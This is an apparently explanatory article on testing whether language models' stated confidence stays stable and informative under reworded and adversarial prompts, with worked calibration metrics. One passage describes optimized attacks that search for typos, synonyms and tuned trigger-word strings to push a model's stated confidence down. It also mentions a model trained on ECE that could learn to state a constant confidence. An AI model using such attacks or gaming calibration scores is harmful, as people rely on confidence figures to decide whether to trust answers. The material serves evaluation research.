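# Testing whether a language model's stated confidence survives reworded and adversarial prompts

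## Stated confidence and what robustness means for it

Stated confidence is how certain a large language model says it is about its output, either as a number such as "90%" or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". Research papers mostly call it verbal or verbalized confidence. A model will give a confidence figure for almost any answer if the prompt asks for one, and people and software use that figure to decide whether to accept the answer, check it or pass the question to someone else. Testing the robustness of stated confidence means checking whether it stays stable when the prompt changes.

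Suppose a user asks a model, "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", and asks how confident it is in its answer. The model answers 1869, with 90% confidence. A second user asks, "The Suez Canal opened in which year?", and the model again answers 1869, but with 70% confidence. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so the chance that 1869 is correct is also the same, even though the model's stated confidence differs by 20 percentage points.

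Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) formalize this complaint in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They treat confidence as a probability over possible states of the world. Both wordings pick out the same event (the canal opened in 1869), so both should get the same probability. They use the Dutch book argument from the philosophy of probability, in which 90% confidence means that 90 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right. An agent with two prices for the same ticket would lose 20 cents to anyone who bought at 70 and sold back at 90, regardless of when the canal opened. Matta and colleagues use this probability as a standard for evaluating models, without assuming that models actually hold such coherent beliefs.

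The argument only works if the answer stays the same. If the second wording had produced 1871 at 70%, that figure would concern a different claim and would not need to match the earlier one. A change of answer after a change of prompt is called an answer flip, and a tester has to record flips alongside the confidence figures. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), which compares models on clinical questions, describes how rewording can shift a model's certainty substantially without changing its answer, or flip its answer while its confidence stays about the same.

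### Where a confidence figure comes from

Asking the model is one of three usual ways to get a confidence figure. Another is to use the probabilities the model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can look up the one for an answer such as "1869" and treat it as the model's confidence.

The weakness of token-probability confidence is that it measures uncertainty about wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). "In 1869" and "It opened in 1869" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so each can score low even when every likely answer gives the same date. A false statement can also score high. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, where every word follows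 naturally from the ones before it. One way around these problems, tested in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

The remaining method measures agreement between repeated answers. The tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts how often each answer appears. If eight replies out of ten give 1869, the confidence in that answer is 80%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) also lists more exotic methods: separate models that learn to predict whether an answer is right, and measures computed from a model's internal states.

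Outside the laboratory the choice is narrower, because the companies that sell access to the strongest models often withhold token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, covers Claude 4.7 and newer models and lists the request for "logprobs" (logarithms of token probabilities) as ignored. OpenAI's error message for the GPT-5 series, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did get token probabilities from those two models after switching off their reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The developer who opened the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got none from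 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older 2.5 Flash had supplied them.

Confidence can still be estimated from agreement among sampled answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this takes one call per sample, so ten samples require ten calls. Stated confidence needs only text and adds little to the call that produces the answer, so busy services often choose it.

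Stated confidence appears to track a model's hidden token probabilities only weakly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, asking each model to rate its own answer from 0 to 10. On the classification tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, close to zero. They describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", but point out that token probabilities are often wrong too, so the mismatch does not show which figure to trust. Because the two differ, a tester has to examine stated confidence in its own right.

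### Two demands on the number

Useful confidence figures have two properties, calibration and discrimination, and a model's figures can have either one without the other. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher confidence figures than wrong ones. A later section gives the usual formulas for both.

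"Robust" can mean that the stated confidence stays the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. It can also mean that the stated confidence stays informative, keeping its calibration and discrimination after the change. People easily confuse these two meanings, and a simple example shows why they shouldn't.

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 950 of 1,000 questions right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. But it has no discrimination, because its 50 wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones. If typing errors added to the questions reduce the number of right answers to 700, the model will still state 95% every time. It would get a perfect score on a robustness test that checks only whether stated confidence changes, even though its confidence is now 25 points too high and doesn't distinguish the 300 wrong answers from the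 right ones.

Real models come close to this. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Because 93.6% of the answers were right, the calibration error was only 0.064, but the stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Matta and colleagues found the same effect under rewording in an open reasoning model called Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They took 1,500 facts, wrote two paraphrased prompts for each, and measured how far confidence moved between paraphrases. Stated confidence and the "True" token both stayed near the extremes of the scale and hardly moved; the paper gives a deviation of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between 16 repeated answers moved by 0.163, which makes it the least robust of the three by this measure, but it was the best at separating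 right answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of factual questions, agreement gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the two steadier measures and 0.5 for guessing. Matta and colleagues call this kind of steadiness vacuous, which seems fair.

Conversely, a rewording might push some confidence figures up ten points and others down ten while leaving calibration and discrimination about where they were. That might not matter to an engineer who only needs the figures to be right on average, but it probably would matter to two doctors who put the same case to the same model in different words and got 70% and 90%.

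A model's stated confidence can be steady, calibrated and discriminating without depending on the answer it gives. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored a hypothetical estimator that used only the question's difficulty. Its calibration error was 0.01 and it ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time, even though it gave every answer to a given question the same confidence. They therefore add a requirement, called sensitivity, that confidence should usually change when the meaning of the answer changes. This is another reason to examine answer flips separately. If a typing error makes a model switch to a worse answer, its confidence should fall to stay calibrated, and a test that penalizes every change in confidence would wrongly lower the model's score.

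### What changes in the input, and where

Testers call any change to the input a perturbation. The mildest perturbations are meaning-preserving edits, such as synonyms, a new word order, typing errors or a different layout. The correct answer and the task stay the same, so the result is easy to judge in principle, but someone has to check that each edit does preserve the meaning. "In what year did workers finish the Suez Canal?" looks like a paraphrase of the question about when it opened, but for many canals the two questions would have different answers.

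Added context and pressure are harder to judge, because sometimes the stated confidence should change. An encyclopedia entry on the canal should raise confidence in 1869, while flattery should have no effect. A user's remark that the date might be 1871 should have an effect somewhere in between, depending on who the user is. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question. This estimate rose when the models were given relevant source material, and it responded appropriately to both good and misleading hints. When adding context, a tester must therefore decide which way the confidence should move before running the model.

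Optimized attacks differ from both in how the tester finds the prompts. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, search for the altered prompt that lowers stated confidence as far as possible while remaining similar enough to the original. Some of their attacks use the same synonyms and typing errors as an ordinary rewording test, but an algorithm tries many of them and keeps the ones that lower confidence. Other attacks add a string of trigger words, which the algorithm has tuned to lower confidence on whatever question follows. Random edits estimate what ordinary users will run into, while a search looks for something close to the worst case, so a model can do well on random edits and badly under attack.

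It also matters which part of the input the tester alters. A typical prompt has up to four parts.

| Part of the input | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In what year did the Suez Canal open? | The Suez Canal opened in which year? |
| System prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service) | You are a helpful history tutor. | You are a tutor who helps people with history. |
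| Worked example | Capital of Peru: Lima, 95% | Capital of Peru: Lima, 80% |
| Elicitation prompt (the instruction that asks for confidence) | Give your confidence from 0 to 100. | State how sure you are, from 0 to 100. |

The parts are not always separate in a real system. Obadinma and Zhu, for instance, keep the user's question separate but combine the request for confidence and the worked example in a single task prompt. It still helps to change one part at a time, because an edit to the question may change the model's answer as well as its confidence, whereas an edit to the elicitation prompt at least leaves the question unchanged.

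*Look It Up* (2025), a study of web search in language models, includes a small test of this last sort. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 queries, using two slightly different phrasings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, and the researchers concluded that the signal was reasonably stable. But correlation alone doesn't establish stability, because it ignores uniform shifts. One phrasing could produce scores 0.2 lower than the other on every query, and the two sets would still correlate perfectly.

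### From the first experiments to robustness

Lin and colleagues were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with the model's actual success rate on problems of that type. The calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, stated confidence had a squared error of 22.0, compared with 37.4 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, with an error of 15.5 compared with 10.4. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied token probabilities and trained scores, without asking models to state their confidence in words. Their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that displayed lettered options, but noticeably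 less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, an early sign that question format affected calibration.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues prompted models for their confidence instead of training them to state it. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Most of those models were closed, so the answer probabilities were estimated from ten repeated samples, which makes them closer to a measure of agreement between samples than to token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results. Across five models, including GPT-4, most stated figures fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, a pattern researchers call saturation. They used paraphrases and misleading hints to generate varied answers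 and measure agreement, but did not study how far the stated confidence itself moved. Obadinma and Zhu studied this in 2025 with attacks on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo and further checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and lowered average confidence by up to 30%. In January 2026, Xia and colleagues tested ordinary prompt changes across 11 models and ten methods of estimating confidence. Most methods gave stable estimates when the prompt changed, but most also struggled to give different estimates to answers with different meanings.

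## Asking a model for its confidence

A tester first has to decide how to ask the model for its confidence. The wording and format of this request, called the elicitation prompt, can change the average stated confidence by 30 percentage points on the same questions. The tester therefore has to keep the choices below fixed while varying anything else.

### In the same reply or afterwards

Asking for the answer and the confidence in one reply takes only a single call and makes clear which answer the confidence figure belongs to. However, the request for confidence is then part of the prompt that produces the answer, so rewording that request may change the answer too.

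If a tester asks for confidence after the model has answered, rewording the request can't change the answer. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the researchers showed each model the question and its own answer, then asked for a number from 0 to 100 in a reply of at most eight tokens. This requires a second, short call to the model.

A second prompt that asks for confidence has to contain the original answer. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, took token probabilities from one prompt and stated confidence from another, which also asked for a new answer. The two answers could differ, so Grimbly recorded both. A tester who recorded only the first might treat 90% confidence in 1869 as confidence in 1871.

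It's less clear that asking in a separate turn changes the stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tried a version called self-probing, in which the model judges an answer without being told that the answer is its own. GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence was between 90% and 97% whichever way they asked. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 43% to 94% on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, but the self-probing prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning within a single reply raised the average to 92%, so the separate turn probably accounts for little of the increase.

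### Reasoning, steps and averages

Obadinma and Zhu ran their main experiments with four procedures for eliciting a model's confidence. The table shows the average confidence each produced on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, before any attack.

| Procedure | What happens | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model gives a letter and a confidence | 88% | 90% |
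| Chain of thought | The model reasons step by step, then gives a letter and a confidence | 89% | 92% |
| Confidence per step | The model rates each step and the final answer; the tester takes the geometric mean | 58% | 62% |
| Average of three | The model does the chain of thought three times with some randomness; the tester averages the confidences and keeps the commonest answer | 88% | 92% |

Asking the model to reason first barely changed the average here. The usual argument for doing so is that it helps with problems that take several steps, and that the model then states its confidence after working through the problem. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that a long reply gets cut off. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) lists replies that ran out of tokens before reaching the confidence figure as one cause of missing values. Models such as GPT-6 Astra always reason,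 so the tester can only choose whether to also ask for visible reasoning.

Asking the model to rate each step gives much lower figures. Obadinma and Zhu combine the *k* ratings with a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the *k*-th root. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 85% give 81%, close to the ordinary average, but 90%, 20% and 90% give 55%, well below the ordinary average of 67%, because a geometric mean gives more weight to low ratings. The result is hard to interpret as the probability that the answer is right. If an answer depends on four independent steps, each 90% likely to be correct, all four will be correct about 66% of the time, yet the geometric mean is 90%. The lower figures are useful for testing because they leave room for confidence to rise as well as fall, but they are not necessarily better calibrated.

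Averaging several replies smooths out random variation but requires more calls. It can also count confidence in one answer toward another. In an example from Obadinma and Zhu, three replies give B at 80%, B at 90% and A at 95%, and the procedure reports B at 88%. The 95% was confidence in A, so it should count against B. Averaging only the replies that chose B gives 85%. If the third reply's confidence in A is accepted, it leaves at most 5% for B, and the average for B drops to 58%. A tester who uses this procedure should keep the individual replies, because a perturbation that splits the vote can leave the average almost unchanged.

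A single reply can give a finer confidence reading than one stated figure. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) includes a prompt format with five numbered estimates, each with its own weight. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes another method, which averages the possible figures, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model puts 80% on 9 and 20% on 8 as the first digit, and is certain of 5 as the second, the weighted reading is 93 instead of 95. In that paper's tests with Qwen3-32B, the plain stated figures had at most 12 distinct values per dataset, while the weighted ones had at least 630. This method is of little use with closed models that withhold token probabilities.

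### Numbers or phrases

A stated confidence number can be compared directly with accuracy if the prompt defines what the number means. Obadinma and Zhu's prompt explains that 80% means a 20% chance of being wrong. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also links the number to the chance of being correct, but then describes 70 as "moderately confident", which brings back the vagueness that numbers are supposed to remove.

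Phrases are closer to how people talk, and they suit a test of ordinary prose replies, but small models can handle them badly. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), models got 59% to 76% of questions right when the prompt asked for numerical confidence, but 0.2% to 4.2% when it asked for a confidence category. Anyone who switches to phrases should check accuracy before looking at confidence.

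The tester then has to turn the phrases into numbers. The simplest way is to fix a list in advance. Obadinma and Zhu offered seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "very uncertain", set the first to 100% and the last to the chance of guessing right, and spaced the rest evenly. With four answer options, the values fall from 100% to 25% in steps of 12.5 points, so "fairly certain", third on the list, means 75%. On a true-or-false question, the same phrase would mean 83%, because the chance of guessing right is 50%.

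This makes comparisons between the two formats unreliable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B's confidence averaged 87% when it was asked for a number and 78% when it was asked for a phrase. The averages don't show whether the model was less sure when asked for a phrase or the even spacing assigned values that were too low to the phrases it used most.

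A fixed list also assumes that everyone reads a phrase the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and represents each hedge by a spread of readings, using a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the typical reading, and its concentration, α + β, shows how closely readers agree. For example, two hedges with a mean of 75% would look the same if each were represented by that single number, but one could have a concentration of 20 and the other a concentration of 2. Readings of the first would typically fall within about 9 points of the mean, and readings of the second within about 25.

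Yeh and colleagues built a dictionary of such curves. They collected hedging expressions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, work each expression into a set of statements that nobody could verify, presumably so that the truth of a statement wouldn't affect its score. Three smaller models each rated every statement three times for how confident it sounded, and the researchers fitted a curve to all the ratings for each expression.

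Readers disagree partly because they attach different probabilities to the same word, and partly because a reply can contain several cues. "I believe it was probably 1869, though sources vary" contains three, and looking each one up in a dictionary won't show how they combine, so Yeh and colleagues have the three models rate the confidence of a whole reply. They checked the models' ratings against ratings by people, but the spread still comes from three models rating repeatedly, so it may not match the disagreement among, say, patients reading medical advice. In a robustness test, rewording a reply might also change the models' ratings even though a person would see no difference.

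### Which scale

Most testers ask for a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether that is a good idea. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, LLaMA-4-Maverick, LLaMA-4-Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. They asked 1,000 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA. Each prompt defined the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty".

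On the 0–100 scale, the models mostly used a few values. Xiong and colleagues had seen this saturation, which can be mistaken for robustness, in older models. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of items and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all items, so a report of 100 was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports a similar pattern in small models, where an average of 91.7% of readable figures were 95 or higher.

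Dai and Wang then tested five scales (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100) and converted each stated confidence to a fraction of the range. The 0–20 scale performed best for all six models and for Llama-3-8B, which they added for this comparison. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point across scales, but stated confidences were more spread out on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five 94% of the time on the 0–100 scale and 61% of the time on the 0–20 scale.

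Whether the spread-out figures are more informative is harder to say. The main evidence is an efficiency ratio from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. Its numerator, meta-d′, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of correct answers with confidence above a threshold, F is the share of incorrect answers above it, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The denominator, d′, should measure performance on the original task, such as how well a listener tells a faint tone from silence. Dividing by d′ adjusts for how hard the task was.

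As printed, though, the paper also computes d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a threshold. If d′ and meta-d′ used the same threshold, their ratio would always be 1. Dividing the reported meta-d′ by the reported ratio gives a d′ of about 2 for each of the six models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. The ratio is therefore roughly half of meta-d′ and shouldn't be read as adjusted for difficulty.

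Some of the difference between scales may come from the choice of thresholds, which were 0.9 and 0.95 of the range. Only one value (10) lies above the 0.9 threshold on the 0–10 scale, compared with two (19 and 20) on the 0–20 scale and ten (91 to 100) on the 0–100 scale.

Dai and Wang also report lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers) on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when they grouped answers by equal slices of the scale, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when they put equal numbers of answers in each group. LLaMA-4-Maverick showed the same pattern. They report AUROC, a threshold-free measure of discrimination (the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one), only for 0–100, so the two scales can't be compared on it. Gemini's reported average AUROC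 of 0.79 also looks wrong, because given how often it said 100 and how often it was right when it did, its AUROC couldn't be much above 0.65 on any of the three datasets. Other researchers have also found that answers crowd onto a few confidence values, but the advantage of 0–20 needs independent replication. Until then, 0–20 is a reasonable second scale to run alongside 0–100.

Raising the bottom of the scale is a worse idea. Moving it to 20 changed little, but on a 60–100 scale meta-d′ fell for every model, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2. The models kept reporting figures near the top rather than using the whole new range. Part of the drop may come from the conversion itself, because a model that still reports 95 now gets a converted confidence of 87.5%, which is below both thresholds.

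Models strongly favor round numbers even on irregular scales. On scales of 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, multiples of five still made up 68% to 83% of reports, although they are only about a fifth of the available numbers. On a 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. Lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced the efficiency ratio by 0.02 for every model.

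### Reading the value and handling missing ones

A program usually extracts the confidence figure from the reply, and small differences in its rules can change the result. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* takes the first whole number, which works if the reply contains nothing else but would give a confidence of 3% for "Of the 3 dates I considered, 1869 is 85% likely". *Hearsay or Fact?* takes the last field labeled as a probability and doesn't fall back on an earlier field if the last has no valid number. A strict format also helps. In pilot runs without an instruction to give a whole number, Dai and Wang got decimals or ranges such as "85–90" in about 8% of replies.

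Some replies will still have no usable confidence figure, and researchers handle these in different ways. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* drops them, which removed 4% to 11% of replies for each combination of model and test. Obadinma and Zhu set the confidence to chance level, which is 25% for four options. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* sets it to 0. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which asks for a confidence in every answer option, replaces a missing value with a neutral 50 and flags it.

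These rules can produce different results from the same replies. For example, a model might answer 1,000 four-option questions. It states 90% confidence in 900 replies, and 810 of those answers are right. The other 100 replies contain an answer but no confidence, and 40 of those answers are right.

| Rule for the 100 replies | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
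| Set confidence to 25% | 83.5% | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| Set confidence to 0 | 81% | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| Set confidence to 25% and count the answer as wrong | 83.5% | 0.025 | 0.76 |

Dropping the replies makes the model look perfectly calibrated because it removes the questions on which the model did worst. Filling in a low value makes the model seem able to tell right answers from wrong ones, though every confidence it stated was 90%. If a typo in the prompt had caused those 100 failures, the chance-level rule would show a 6.5-point fall in average confidence even though no stated confidence had changed.

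Confidence figures were missing for at most 5.9% of questions in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, but the researchers note that scoring them as 0 can still shift the results. Dropping replies without a figure is harmless only if the figures are missing at random, which *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* explicitly assumes. That assumption is doubtful because a model may well fail to give a number precisely when it is unsure. Some of the dropped replies in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, for example, said things like "somewhat confident".

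Testers should at least report the parse rate, the share of replies with a readable confidence, for every version of the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the parse rate separately and averages confidence only over prompt versions where it is at least 80%. *Hearsay or Fact?* has the most careful rule. If a reply has no valid figure, the researchers repeat the prompt once, and if that fails too, they record the value as missing. They then redo the analysis with every missing value set to 0 or 100, whichever is worse for their conclusion. In the example above, that puts the average confidence between 81% and 91%, so an average of 85% from a reworded prompt with no missing values wouldn't show that confidence had fallen.

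## Scoring calibration on a single set of prompts

Once every answer has a readable confidence figure, the tester marks each answer right or wrong and compares the marks with the figures. The ten answers below, seven of them right, show how the usual measures work.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 5 | 83.3% | 11.7 points |
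| 90% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 40 points |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each row. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and all three points here lie below it, which means the model is overconfident.

### Four measures

Signed overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. The mean confidence is (6 × 95 + 2 × 90 + 2 × 70) / 10 = 89%, and the accuracy is 70%, so signed overconfidence is 0.19. A negative value would mean underconfidence. This measure can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that stated 95% on questions it gets right half the time, and 50% on an equal number that it gets right 95% of the time, would have a signed overconfidence of zero.

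Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by taking the size of the gap in each group of answers, whatever its direction:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers. With one group per stated value, the ten answers give 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.19. This equals the signed overconfidence because every group is overconfident. If both answers at 70% had been right, that group would have been underconfident by 30 points, signed overconfidence would have fallen to 0.09, and ECE would have risen to 0.21. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of signed overconfidence on the same answers, which gives readers a way to check published figures.

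The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c* and the answer's correctness *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the six answers at 95%, five right and one wrong, add 0.915. The two at 90% add 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and the two at 70% add 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The total is 2.315, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.2315, where lower is better. Almost all of the total comes from the three wrong answers.

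*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance of winning a bet that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A tie counts as half a win:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Each of the five right answers at 95% ties with the wrong answer at 95% and beats the other two, which adds 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. The right answer at 90% beats one wrong answer, ties with one and loses to one, which adds 1.5. The right answer at 70% ties with one and loses to two, which adds 0.5. AUROC is therefore 14.5/21, or about 0.69.

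All four measures require each answer to be marked either right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the Brier score, and it makes long replies that are mostly right hard to score.

The next table shows how the measures change when the ten answers change. In the last row, two answers that were right, one at 95% confidence and one at 90%, are now wrong.

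| Change | Signed overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2315 | 0.69 |
| Lower every confidence by 19 points | 0 | 0.088 | 0.1954 | 0.69 |
| State 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.50 |
| Two more answers wrong, same confidences | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.4015 | 0.66 |

Lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC at 0.69, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Lowering the confidences removes the signed overconfidence but not the ECE, because the 95% group is now underconfident and the other two groups are still overconfident.

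Stating 70% every time gives a perfect ECE with no discrimination, like the model in the first section that always stated 95%. The Brier score also improves, from 0.2315 to 0.21, even though discrimination gets worse. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together for this reason.

The Brier score can be separated into two parts. The part due to miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, averaged across groups and weighted by group size, which is 0.048 here. The remaining 0.183 is the Brier score the model would have had if each group's confidence had matched its accuracy. Stating the overall accuracy *a* as the confidence every time would give a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The ten original confidences do slightly worse than that.

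### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating anything other than the probability it actually believes. The Brier score meets this condition. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the first is smallest when *c* equals *p*. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.2725.

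ECE is not proper. Suppose a model can tell that half of its answers are 90% likely to be right and the other half 50%. If it states those figures, its ECE on a very large set of questions will be zero. If it states 70% every time, its ECE will also be zero. The Brier score is better for the informative figures (0.17) than for the constant one (0.21). On a small set, the constant can even have the better ECE. With ten answers, five of each kind, the expected ECE is about 0.15 for the informative figures and about 0.10 for the constant, because chance moves the accuracy of a group of five more than that of a group of ten.

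Xia and colleagues show the same problem in their simulation of 100,000 questions. An estimator that always stated 0.5, the average accuracy, had an ECE of 0.00, the same as an oracle that knew which answers were right. The constant estimator's Brier score was 0.25 and its AUROC was 0.50.

An improper score can do harm in training, because a model rewarded only for low ECE could learn to state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC as well for this reason. In testing, ECE is still useful for describing the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, as long as another metric measures discrimination.

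### Groups, small samples and ties

Most software computes ECE with ten equal-width bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). Models mostly state multiples of five, so many of their figures lie on the edge between two bins. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 95 right, then states 95% for another 100 and gets 90 right. If the program puts 90% in the top bin, both sets of answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, and ECE is zero. If it puts 90% in the bin below, the same answers give an ECE of 0.05.

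Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin can cancel out. Dai and Wang recomputed ECE with different numbers of bins for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, using the 0–100 scale. It was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 0.115 to 0.145. Published ECE values are hard to compare unless the papers used the same bins.

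Bins with equal numbers of answers also have a problem when a few confidence values dominate. GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence for 42% of its answers, so ten equal bins would spread those answers across five or six bins, using an irrelevant rule such as their order in the file. With so few distinct values, it's simpler to use one group per value and publish the count and accuracy of each. Rare values can be merged with their neighbors, provided the tester fixes the rule for merging before looking at the results.

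Small groups make ECE too high. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% on ten questions will most often get nine right, but it will often get eight or ten. Chance alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.07, which falls to about 0.008 with 1,000 questions. Dividing a modest test set among many confidence values therefore makes a model look worse calibrated than it is.

The usual way to show sampling error is a bootstrap interval. The program draws ten answers at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the score, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Dai and Wang used 10,000 repetitions. For the ten answers here, the interval for signed overconfidence runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so ten answers are too few to tell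 whether the model is overconfident.

Bootstrap intervals need some care with the other measures. ECE can't go below zero, and resampling adds random variation to each group, so the interval will usually exclude zero even for a calibrated model. An interval of 0.03 to 0.09 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration by itself. It's safer to test the signed gap, or to simulate a calibrated model with the same confidences and see its ECE. AUROC is undefined for the roughly 3% of resamples from the ten answers that contain no wrong answers. A tester who finds very few wrong answers should report how many there were.

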